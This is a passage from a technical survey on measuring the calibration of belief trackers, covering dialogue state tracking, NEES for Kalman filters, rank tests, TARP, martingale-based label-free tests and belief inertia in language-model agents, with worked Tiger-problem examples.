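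For the fine-tuned model, combining the confidences hardly changed the AUC but cut the ECE from 0.164 to 0.018. The regression mostly corrected the scale of the token confidence, which AUC doesn't measure. Fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the AUC of the token confidence from 0.624 to 0.722 but left its ECE at 0.164, so the model became better at ranking its answers without becoming better calibrated. The lowest ECE in the study, 0.011, came from the version of Llama 3 that got only 14.7% of turns right.

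The models' self-reported confidence scores were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sun and colleagues also used a second prompt to ask a model how likely its answer was to be correct. This raised GPT-4's AUC only to 0.542 and lowered its ECE to 0.303.

It isn't clear that GPT-4 was overconfident, because the study gives no signed gap between confidence and accuracy. The model's slot F-measure was 82.7%. This measure combines the share of predicted slot-value pairs that are right with the share of true pairs that the model finds, so at least 70% of the predicted pairs must have been right. Overconfidence alone therefore could not have produced an ECE above 0.30. The ECE was 0.345, so either some of the stated confidences were too low or the two measures cover different pairs. The second explanation seems plausible, since the F-measure may include old values carried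 forward by the rule, while the ECE may cover only new ones.

The fine-tuned model's stated confidence has a more obvious fault, which is that its training targets don't depend on whether its own answers are right. To create the targets, Sun and colleagues had a language model rate each turn as easy, medium or hard. They then drew a random number between 0.9 and 1.0 for easy turns, 0.8 and 0.9 for medium turns, and 0.7 and 0.8 for hard turns. Turns without one of these ratings got 0.5. A model that learned these targets perfectly would never state a confidence below 0.7 on a rated turn, however often it was wrong. After fine-tuning, the AUC of the stated confidence fell from 0.561 to 0.506, close to chance.

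Token confidence is a real probability, but only of a particular piece of text. If a model that believes the user wants a guest house divides its probability between "guest house" and "guesthouse", each spelling gets only part of it, so the model looks less confident than it is. A tester can add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same value if there are few enough of them.

Slots that the model leaves out are harder to score. SUMBT gives a probability to "none" for every slot on every turn, so a test can penalise it for confidently missing a request. Sun and colleagues attach confidences only to the pairs that a model writes down, so a request that it overlooks has none. A model could therefore reach a low ECE on its stated pairs and still miss many of the user's requests. To include omissions, the tester can ask the model about each empty slot separately and score the probability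 of "none", although this takes many more calls.

Language models have an advantage in joint tests because they can give a probability for the whole written state without assuming that the slots are independent. The model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so the product of the token probabilities is the joint probability of the complete list. The model could write the same state with different spellings and in different orders, so the tester adds the probabilities of these versions before comparing the total with joint goal accuracy.

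## Scoring a belief over continuous quantities

A robot's position can be any point in a building. A belief about it usually gives each exact point zero probability, so a tester can't group predictions by the probability of the top answer. Instead, the tester checks how often the truth falls inside regions that the tracker assigns a given probability, or compares the tracker's errors with the errors it predicted. These tests can detect overconfidence, but a tracker that ignores all its observations can still pass them in their usual form.

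### Coverage

To measure coverage, the tester needs cases with a known true state, either from a simulator or from recordings with accurate reference data.

1. Choose a level, such as 95%.
2. For each case, build a region that contains 95% of the tracker's belief.
3. Check whether the true state lies inside it.
4. Compute the share of cases in which it does. This share is the coverage at the 95% level.
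5. Repeat for other levels and plot coverage against level.

As in a reliability diagram, a calibrated tracker's curve lies on the diagonal and an overconfident tracker's lies below it.

Many regions contain 95% of a belief's probability, and testers usually use the smallest, called the highest-density region. It includes every point where the belief's density exceeds a threshold, which the tester lowers until the region holds 95%. If the robot could be in either of two similar corridors, the region has two separate parts.

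The tester can compute the whole calibration curve from one number per case, the share of the belief's probability that lies where its density is higher than at the true state. If that share is 80%, the true state is inside every highest-density region with a level above 80% and outside every one with a level below 80%.

With 300 independent cases, the measured coverage at the 95% level has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points; with 5,000 cases, it is about 0.3. Successive steps of one run aren't independent, so many short runs are more informative than a few long ones.

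### Normalised estimation error squared

Many tracking filters represent a belief as a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the estimate, and its covariance matrix P contains the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. The Kalman filter, the best-known example, computes the exact posterior when the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian with known covariances.

The standard test for these filters is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

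NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

Here e is the true state minus the estimate. With a single quantity, NEES is the squared error divided by the stated variance, so an error of 2 metres with a stated standard deviation of 1 metre gives 4. If the estimate is unbiased and its errors have covariance Σ,

average NEES = trace(P⁻¹ Σ)

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) tests whether a tracker's reported covariance P matches the actual covariance Σ of its errors. It is defined as eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the error in the estimate. For an unbiased estimate, the average NEES is the trace of P⁻¹Σ, which equals the number of dimensions n when P equals Σ. An average above n indicates overconfidence, but a bias in the estimate also raises the average.

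Suppose a tracker of a two-dimensional position reports a covariance that is a quarter of the true one, so its standard deviations are half as large as they should be. Its normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is then four times too large and averages 8 instead of 2. The tracker's 95% region contains the points where NEES is below 5.99, so the true position falls inside only when the correct NEES would have been below 5.99/4, or about 1.50. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the probability of that is 1 − exp(−1.50/2), or 53%.

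| Stated level | Coverage with a quarter of the true covariance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 95% | 53% |
| 99% | 68% |

Multiplying the covariance by 4 would correct this tracker's coverage at every confidence level. Without that correction, a user who wanted 95% coverage would have to ask for the 99.9994% region.

A single NEES value is weak evidence about calibration, because even a calibrated two-dimensional filter produces a value above 7.4 in 2.5% of cases. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) therefore recommends averaging over many simulated runs. With 50 independent runs, a calibrated two-dimensional filter's average NEES at a given time step falls between 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of tests.

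Errors in different coordinates can also cancel in the average. If the stated variance is two-thirds of the true one in the first coordinate and twice the true one in the second, NEES averages 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as for a calibrated belief. Computing NEES separately for each coordinate would reveal both errors.

Because NEES can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, overconfidence moves it much further than underconfidence does. The 2021 paper *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* corrects this asymmetry with a logarithm. For a two-dimensional state, a covariance four times too small gives log(8/2) = 1.39, and one four times too large gives log(0.5/2) = −1.39. The paper takes the absolute value, but keeping the sign shows whether the filter is overconfident.

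The expected value also depends on the definition. Some papers divide NEES by n, so that the target is 1. *Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty* (2021) adapts NEES to a Laplace distribution by dividing the squared error by the square of the scale parameter b. The paper gives the expected value as 1, but a Laplace distribution has variance 2b², so the correct value is 2. A tester who used 1 as the target would wrongly judge a calibrated estimator overconfident.

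NEES requires the true state, which a deployed tracker rarely has. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) instead compares each new measurement with the filter's prediction of it. But measurement noise can hide an error in the belief. Suppose a sensor has a noise variance of 100, and the filter predicts a position with a variance of 1 when the true error variance is 4. Both scores should average 1, but NEES averages 4 while NIS averages 104/101, or about 1.03.

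### NEES results for tracking filters

*Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on a simulated object moving along a line. The state consists of position and velocity, so a calibrated filter's normalized estimation error squared (NEES) should average 2. The noise in the position measurements switched at random between two variances, one ten times the other. The tests covered five overall noise levels, with 1,000 runs of 150 steps each.

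| Filter | Squared error at the highest noise level, relative to the best filter | NEES at that level | NEES across all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter given the current noise variance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Kalman filter given only the average variance | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cholesky KalmanNet, an earlier neural filter | 1.7 | 21 | 3.2 to 27 |
| Recursive KalmanNet | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

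The two neural filters were almost equally accurate at the highest noise level, but Cholesky KalmanNet's NEES was about ten times too high. An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee an accurate covariance, because some training losses score only the estimate. *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (Kloss, Martius and Bohg, 2020) describes one such loss, the squared error.

The Kalman filter that was given only the average variance of the measurement noise had a perfect normalized estimation error squared (NEES), even though its squared error was twice that of the best filter. It was overconfident after noisy measurements and underconfident after precise ones, and the two effects cancelled in the average.

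Recursive KalmanNet's good result may not hold when conditions change. In a French follow-up with the same main title, *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), the model's estimates stayed accurate under different measurement noise, but its covariances didn't always match its errors.

Hand-designed filters can also make large errors in covariance. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) tested them on battery monitoring and navigation using NEES divided by n, which should average 1. Established filters could be overconfident by several orders of magnitude when measurement noise was low, and one scored between 1,300 and 4,100. If its errors were similar in every direction, its stated standard deviations were 36 to 64 times too small.

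Scaling the covariance can't always make a filter consistent. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulated drone tracker had an average NEES of 23.29, when a consistent filter would average about 4. No single setting for the measurement noise made the tracker consistent, partly because its errors in direction were occasionally much larger than a Gaussian would predict.

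A few steps with a tiny predicted covariance can dominate the average NEES, so it helps to also report the share of steps on which NEES falls within its expected range. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which presents a robot filter with learned covariances, counts the steps within the range expected 95% of the time, which is 2.7 to 19 for the filter's combined state. Values above the range indicate overconfidence and values below it indicate underconfidence, so they should be counted separately.

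### Rank tests

A rank test examines one quantity at a time and requires only samples from the belief. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe this procedure:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, the belief before any observations, and simulate observations from it.
2. Give the observations to the system and draw a fixed number of samples from its belief, for example 99.
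3. Count the samples that are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, here between 0 and 99.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the belief is the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the samples, so the histogram of ranks is flat. If the belief is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the samples, so the ranks collect at both ends. For a Gaussian belief about one quantity, the shares are as follows.

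| Belief | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation half the correct size | 26% | 10% | 26% | ∪ |
| Standard deviation twice the correct size | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | ∩ |
| Correct width, mean one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | Rising to the right |

Talts and colleagues warn that correlated samples also produce spikes at both ends of the histogram. A particle filter that has copied a few states many times could therefore look overconfident for this reason alone. They suggest about 20 simulations per bar and add a grey band showing how much the bars of a flat histogram would vary by chance.

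### Why a tracker that returns the prior passes

A tracker that ignores its observations and always returns the prior is calibrated but useless, like the Tiger tracker that always outputs 0.5. Its rank histogram is flat because the true value and the samples are all drawn from the prior. Its 95% region never changes and contains 95% of the true values by construction. Its NEES averages n because the prior's covariance correctly describes the errors.

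Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, give an example in which 50 precise measurements reduce the standard deviation from 1 in the prior to 0.014 in the exact posterior. As an estimate of that posterior, the prior is about 70 times too wide, yet it passes a test of highest-density coverage.

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), the alternative from Lemos and colleagues, picks a reference point for each case and computes the share of the belief's samples that lie closer to it than the true state does. Under the exact posterior, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Lemos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if coverage is correct for every way of choosing the reference point from the observations, the belief must be the exact posterior. A practical test tries only one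 or a few ways, so passing it does not prove that the belief is exact.

TARP's reference point has to depend on the observations. When Lemos and colleagues chose it independently of them, the prior also passed the test. The prior failed when they placed the point near the first measurement, because the true state was usually closer to that point than most samples from the prior were.

TARP needs distances but no densities, so it also works in many dimensions. Lemos and colleagues used it on reconstructed galaxy images with 256 unknown pixel values, where it distinguished an exact sampler from a biased one. When a belief is overconfident, its samples tend to be either nearly all closer to the reference point than the truth is or nearly all farther away. The share of closer samples therefore clusters near 0 and 1 across tests, so the TARP curve doesn't simply fall below the diagonal. *Inverse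 Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) summarises TARP by the curve's average absolute distance from the diagonal, which measures the size of the error but can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Rank tests can also detect a tracker that ignores its observations, if the ranked quantity depends on those observations. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, recommend ranking the likelihood, the probability of the observations given each sampled state. If the tracker only draws states from the prior, the true state usually explains the observations much better than those draws do, so its rank is too often high.

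In tests with three observations, ranking the joint likelihood took only a handful of simulations to expose a belief that used only the prior, and about 20 to expose one that ignored an observation. When a belief ignored one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but ranking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault relatively quickly. A tester who suspects that a tracker discards certain observations can therefore rank their likelihoods separately, if the observation probabilities are known. The ordinary rank tests passed a belief that had the right spread in each coordinate but no correlation between coordinates, and ranking the joint likelihood exposed this fault too.

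The log loss is a simpler check. For a continuous quantity, it is the negative logarithm of the belief's density at the true state. In Lemos and colleagues' example with 50 measurements, the prior's expected log loss is 4.26 higher than the exact posterior's. For the two-dimensional tracker with a quarter of the true covariance, the expected log loss is 1.61 higher than the exact posterior's.

### Overconfidence in neural posterior estimators

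Scientists use neural networks to infer the parameters of simulators, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, from observations. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured the coverage of these methods on a large scale. The results apply to belief trackers only by analogy, because the estimated parameters are static and the methods don't update a belief after each new observation.

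They tested seven methods. Two train a network once and apply it to any observation. Neural posterior estimation outputs the belief directly. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and observations from random pairs, then derives the belief from the classifier's output. The other five methods, three sequential neural methods and two versions of approximate Bayesian computation, start again for each observation. In its basic form, approximate Bayesian computation uses no network and keeps the parameter values whose simulated results resemble the observation.

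The seven benchmarks were an artificial problem, particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars, and gravitational waves. Training used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. The researchers tested coverage on at least 5,000 new cases for the two reusable methods. The other methods required a new round of inference for every case, so the researchers used only 300 cases and skipped the combinations that required the most computation.

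Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with the methods that start again for each observation, but running many simulations didn't guarantee adequate coverage. With 300 cases, coverage at the 50% level has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small shortfalls for those methods could be due to chance.

Hermans and colleagues suggest that the sequential methods may reinforce their own errors. These methods use an early belief to select the next simulations, so if that belief wrongly excludes a value, they don't run the simulations that would correct the mistake. A tracker that selects which observations to collect could fail in a similar way.

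Averaging five networks trained separately on the same data consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the data didn't always help, perhaps because each network then saw fewer distinct examples.

### More conservative estimators

Hermans and colleagues prefer methods that err towards underconfidence, because wrongly ruling out a plausible value can mislead later research. They call an estimator conservative if its coverage is at least as high as the stated level. The prior is also conservative by this definition, so they recommend measuring how much better the belief predicts the true parameters than the prior does.

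*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a thesis posted online in 2026, develops two remedies for overconfidence. One is balancing, which adds a training constraint that favours calibrated or underconfident beliefs. Delaunoy introduced it for neural ratio estimation, extended it to other methods, and reports that balanced estimators are often close to calibrated or underconfident.

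The other remedy is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Delaunoy designed a prior over the weights for this kind of inference and found less overconfidence than in similar methods without Bayesian networks. Unlike balancing, this approach can work with few simulations, which helps when each one takes a lot of computation.

*Bayesian KalmanNet* (Dahan, Revach and colleagues, 2023) applies Bayesian neural networks to tracking. The original KalmanNet uses a network to decide how strongly each measurement should change the estimate, but it doesn't output a covariance. The Bayesian version runs several random draws of the network and computes the covariance from their outputs. Dahan and colleagues report reliable covariances on synthetic data and in a navigation problem, including when the filter had an inaccurate model of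 the motion. They measure reliability by the average gap between estimated and actual variances, which doesn't show whether the estimates were too small or too large.

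## Testing the belief over time and on unfamiliar data

The scores described so far pool a tracker's beliefs from every step, which can hide that the tracker is underconfident early in an episode and overconfident late in it. Beliefs at successive steps also have to be consistent with each other, so a tester can check some of their properties without knowing the true state. All of these results apply only to data like the test data, and a tracker that guides an agent's actions influences what data it will see.

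### Calibration by time step

Suppose a dialogue tracker gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 at both turn 2 and turn 10. It is right 90% of the time at turn 2 but 70% of the time at turn 10, perhaps because some callers have changed their minds by then. Its average accuracy across the two turns is 80%, so the signed gap and the ECE are both zero. A tester can find errors hidden by this averaging as follows.

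1. At every step of every test episode, record the belief, the true state, the step number, the number of informative observations so far, and the number of steps since the hidden state last changed.
2. Compute the signed gap, a calibration error and a proper score for each step, or for bands of steps if the data are thin.
3. Do the same for each number of informative observations.
4. Do the same for each number of steps since the last change.
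5. Resample whole episodes to get an interval for every result.

The number of steps can differ a lot from the amount of evidence. A caller's greeting, for example, takes up a turn but gives no information about the restaurant. The tester should decide which observations count as informative before looking at the beliefs. In the Tiger problem, every growl counts, and the double-counting tracker gives the following results.

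| Growls heard | Average confidence | Share right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.850 | +0.120 |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.850 | +0.022 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.939 | +0.049 |

The gap shrinks after two growls only because the growls sometimes conflict, and the tracker then correctly returns to a belief of 0.5. A tester who measured calibration only after two growls would miss most of the fault.

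Confidence and accuracy need to be compared at each step. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a language-model agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% as it researched questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. Its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183. If the agent's beliefs had been calibrated throughout and the spread of confidence had stayed the same, that rise in confidence would have lowered the score by about 0.02. So the agent was either underconfident at the start or overconfident at the end, and only confidence minus accuracy at each stage would show which.

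Late steps come only from long episodes, which may be the hard ones. A tracker can therefore seem to become overconfident over time only because the easy episodes have ended. Comparing early and late steps of the same long episodes avoids this.

Splitting results by how recently the hidden state changed needs more care, because the tracker doesn't observe the change directly. Suppose the tiger swaps doors with probability 0.1 before the next growl. The prediction step should then lower a belief of 0.97 to 0.876, and a tracker that omits this step is overconfident by about 9 percentage points. But in episodes where the tiger did swap, even the exact posterior assigns 0.876 to a door that is right 3% of the time. The exact posterior must be calibrated within any group defined by the tracker's observations, but not within groups defined by hidden facts. Results grouped by time since a change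 therefore measure how quickly a tracker recovers, and the tester should compare them with those of an exact or hand-built filter.

Recovery can also take longer for some parts of a belief than for others. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model that read 1,000 random numbers averaging 300, followed by numbers averaging 700. The average of its predictions soon settled at the new level, but their variance jumped after the switch and took longer to settle. Someone checking only the average would have concluded too early that the model had recovered. Some extra uncertainty is reasonable just after such a switch.

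Resampling whole episodes matters because errors persist from one step to the next. With m steps per episode and a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two of them, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent steps. If 100 episodes have 20 steps each and ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 steps give an average about as precise as 190 independent steps would, and an interval that treats them as independent is about a third as wide as it should be.

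### Two tests that need no labels

When the hidden state stays fixed, a correct belief can't be expected to move in a known direction. If an agent could predict that tomorrow's belief would be lower on average, it should already have lowered today's. For every state s, then,

E[bₜ₊₁(s) | everything observed up to t] = bₜ(s)

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In Tiger, after one growl from the left, the exact posterior for the left door is 0.85. The next growl has a 0.745 probability of also coming from the left, which would raise the belief to 0.97. Otherwise, the belief falls to 0.5. The average belief after the next growl is 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85, the same as before the growl. The double-counting tracker starts from 0.97, and its average after the next growl is 0.87, so its belief falls on average.

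A tester can check this by regressing each change in belief on the belief before it:

bₜ₊₁ − bₜ = β₀ + β₁ · bₜ + error

Both coefficients should be zero. A negative β₁ means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. β₁ is −0.21 for the double-counting tracker's second growl.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a related test from the same property. For a yes/no question they define the movement of a belief as (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)² and its uncertainty as b(1 − b). A correct belief should change a lot only when it learns a lot, so the expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra:

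movement − fall in uncertainty = (2bₜ − 1)(bₜ − bₜ₊₁)

Given the history, the first factor is known and the second averages zero, so their product also averages zero. With more than two states, the tester adds up the movements and the falls in uncertainty across all the states.

The next table shows the results of both tests on the second growl. The half-counting tracker is underconfident because it takes the square root of the odds each growl supports.

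| Tracker | Belief after one growl | Average after the next | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Double-counting | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.057 | −0.035 |
| Half-counting | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.026 | 0.050 |

The double-counting tracker's uncertainty rises on average, because one growl makes it almost certain and a conflicting second growl returns its belief to 0.5. Its movement exceeds its fall in uncertainty, which is negative here, by 0.092. The tester needs many second growls to estimate these averages, but never has to look behind the doors.

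Augenblick and Rabin recommend a simple test of the average difference only when the movements in the data add up to at least 3. The exact posterior's movements at the second growl take about 72 episodes to reach that total. A single episode can show that a tracker moves too much if its belief swings wildly, but it can't show that a tracker moves too little. For example, a correct belief that starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A tracker that starts there, goes to 0.97 and then jumps three times between 0.97 and 0.03 exceeds that total.

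They also applied the test to existing forecasts. More than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events moved their beliefs 20% more than their uncertainty fell. An algorithm that estimates the chance of winning a baseball game during play erred slightly in the other direction.

Entropy alone doesn't work as a substitute. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* suggests measuring the information gained from an observation by how much the belief's entropy falls. After one growl, entropy falls by 0.39 bits for the exact posterior and 0.80 bits for the double-counting tracker, so the tracker appears to have gained about twice as much information. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected fall in entropy should equal the expected KL divergence between successive beliefs, so a tester who prefers entropy can compare those two quantities.

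### What the tests miss

A tracker whose belief never changes passes both tests, whatever that belief is. So does one that goes to 0.97 after the first growl and stays there, even though it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. By symmetry, its average belief after the first growl is still 0.5, and its movement of 0.221 equals its fall in uncertainty. Both are zero for every later growl.

The tester can detect this tracker's overconfidence if the true state is known at the end. The tester adds the truth, y, which is 1 or 0, as a last belief. The movement from p to y is (p − y)², the yes/no Brier score. The uncertainty removed is p(1 − p), the score that p would earn on average if it were the correct probability. Here the movement is 0.142 and the uncertainty removed is 0.029.

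The movement test also can't detect errors in updates that start from a belief of 0.5, because 2bₜ − 1 is then zero. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of beliefs that always move from 0.5 to 0.75, which violate the martingale property but pass the movement test. The average-change test detects this error. Neither test detects a calibrated tracker that ignores some of the evidence, such as the Tiger tracker that always outputs 0.5. Opposite errors in different episodes can also cancel out.

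Noise can make a correct tracker fail. Language models may give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this alone makes a rational agent seem to overreact in both tests. Independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the movement at each step. With a standard deviation of 0.05, noise adds 0.1 over 20 steps, which is large compared with the expected total of 0.25 for a correct belief starting at 0.5. The tester can estimate σ² by asking each question several times, then subtract the movement that noise adds.

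The hidden state has to stay fixed during the test. When the agent opens a door and someone moves the tiger, a correct belief returns to 0.5 and would fail the test. The tester can stop at each such change or choose a question whose answer doesn't change, such as where the tiger was at step 3. The tester can also safely leave out steps because of something that happened before them, such as the agent's decision to stop listening, but not because of how the episode ended.

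### Consistency tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave language models lists of 50 random zeros and ones and had each model continue the list many times. If a model has a consistent belief about the share of ones, the average value shouldn't drift as the list continues. Over 25 new values, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 values, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test.

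The spread of a model's continuations also gives an estimate of its uncertainty about the share of ones. GPT-3.5 was too certain when it had seen few values, and its uncertainty then fell too slowly as the list grew. A score pooled over all list lengths would have mixed these two errors. These results come from models that are now several generations old.

In these experiments the model generated its own new observations, so the test is weaker than the Tiger version with real growls. It can show that a model contradicts itself, but not that its beliefs match the world. For example, the double-counting tracker's beliefs would be exactly right if growls were correct 97% of the time, so the tracker would pass if it also generated growls at that rate.

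*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly, with a list of its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

Reducing drift didn't reliably improve calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the five starting answers raised the ECE from 0.127 to 0.197, although accuracy rose from 50% to 78% and the summed Brier score improved from 0.643 to 0.432. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to remove the drift. With five starting answers, the fine-tuned model's ECE on these questions was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for asking the original model once. On a set of science questions with one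 starting answer, its ECE was 0.194, worse than the 0.125 from asking once. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for a Bayesian belief but doesn't guarantee calibration.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the regression slope β₁ to study how beliefs change while a model reasons. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from a debating forum and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate language model estimated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

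The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum. At a slope of 0.037, a belief of 0.8 gains about 0.02 more per step than a belief of 0.2. For the paper decisions, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but that matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. Three of the 18 slopes are negative, and the average with signs included is 0.057.

He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as entrenchment, but the sign alone doesn't establish overconfidence. The half-counting Tiger tracker, for example, is underconfident but has a slope of +0.28. A positive slope means that the early beliefs were too moderate or the later ones too extreme, and telling which requires comparing the beliefs with outcomes. In forecasting, combinations with a slope near 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, which is some evidence of overconfidence.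 He and colleagues could not show such a link for the paper decisions.

Random errors by the judging model would lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive results, but a consistent tendency to read longer arguments as more confident could. The other judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's (0.72 to 0.88), but those judges might share this tendency. The models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to it.

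When a reference posterior is available, a tester can compare the model's updates directly with the reference updates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlates models' updates about an opponent with Bayesian updates and reports that the agreement declines over the rounds of a game. In early rounds, beliefs read from the network's internal state agreed with the Bayesian updates better than the beliefs the model stated. A correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size, though, because a model that made every update twice as large as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

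*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses changes in a human crowd's average forecast as the reference. For yes/no questions, it converts the crowd's probability with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73. The result can be used to compare the direction and timing of updates, but not to judge calibration.

Another label-free check is to shuffle the evidence when its order shouldn't matter. In Tiger, two growls from the left and one from the right justify a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door, whatever order they come in. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* reports that a model's beliefs were mostly stable when the researchers reworded the evidence but not when they reordered it.

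### Belief inertia

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call an agent's failure to update its beliefs after an observation "belief inertia". In one of their examples, an agent sees a knife on a table and then decides it still needs to find one. They collected 100 such cases from language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Some agents had learned by imitating examples and others by reinforcement learning.

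To read an agent's belief, they added a yes/no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box, and compared the logits of the two possible first words of the answer:

s(history) = logit(yes) − logit(no)

belief value = s(history) − s(empty history)

They then reversed the sign when the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief. They took this reading before the agent acted, after it acted but before the result, and after it had seen the result.

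The value was close to zero before the action and strongly negative after it, which means the agent had formed a firm but wrong expectation of the result. When the agent saw the actual result, the value rose only slightly and stayed negative. Both kinds of agent showed this pattern.

Wang and colleagues chose the cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the results don't show how common inertia is. The belief value also measures how much the history changes s, not how confident the agent is. If s is 2 both with and without the history, the belief value is zero, as if the agent had no opinion, but the agent would still favour "yes" over "no" with a probability of 0.88. To test calibration, the tester would have to convert s itself into a probability and compare it with outcomes on a sample that included ordinary steps.

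In a further experiment, the researchers added a description of the true state to the history. The belief values became positive and the agents completed more tasks. This suggests that a wrong belief was holding the agents back, although almost any agent would benefit from being told the answer. Repeating the ignored observation would have been a useful control, because it would add emphasis but no new information.

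Their remedy makes the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and revise a written belief. With DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that they prompted but didn't train, success rates rose by 0.7 to 8.0 percentage points. With two small models that they trained, success rates rose by 1.5 to 31.6 points. The largest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks, where success rose from 13.7% to 45.3%. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether the written beliefs were calibrated.

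A tester can measure inertia more precisely when the observation probabilities are known and the hidden state is fixed. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in the log-odds of two states after each observation, which in Tiger is 1.73 per growl. Regressing the tracker's actual changes on the correct ones gives a slope of 1 for the exact posterior, 2 for the double-counting tracker and 0 for complete inertia. Language-model agents can also show the opposite of inertia. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe some that settle on a wrong hypothesis after a single observation.

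### Changed data

Even an exact posterior becomes overconfident if the world changes and the model used to compute it doesn't. Suppose the growls in Tiger start pointing to the tiger's door only 70% of the time, while the tracker still assumes 85%. After one growl, the tracker gives that door a probability of 0.85, but the tiger is there only 70% of the time. After two growls from the same door, it gives 0.97, when the correct probability is 0.84.

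*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the standard early study of such changes, tested classifiers on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as increasingly blurred or noisy images. Calibration worsened with every method as the difference grew. A temperature fitted to the original data worked well on that data but much less well on the changed data. Ensembles performed best overall on the changed data. Most of these classifiers handled single inputs, and a tracker could do worse because it can carry an error from one step into the next.

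Results from trackers are more scattered. Recursive KalmanNet's covariances do not match its errors under unfamiliar noise. For language models, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* tested a very mild change by adding an irrelevant administrative sentence to the evidence. This shifted the answer probabilities of two models by average total variation distances of 0.047 and 0.072, in 12 scenarios per model.

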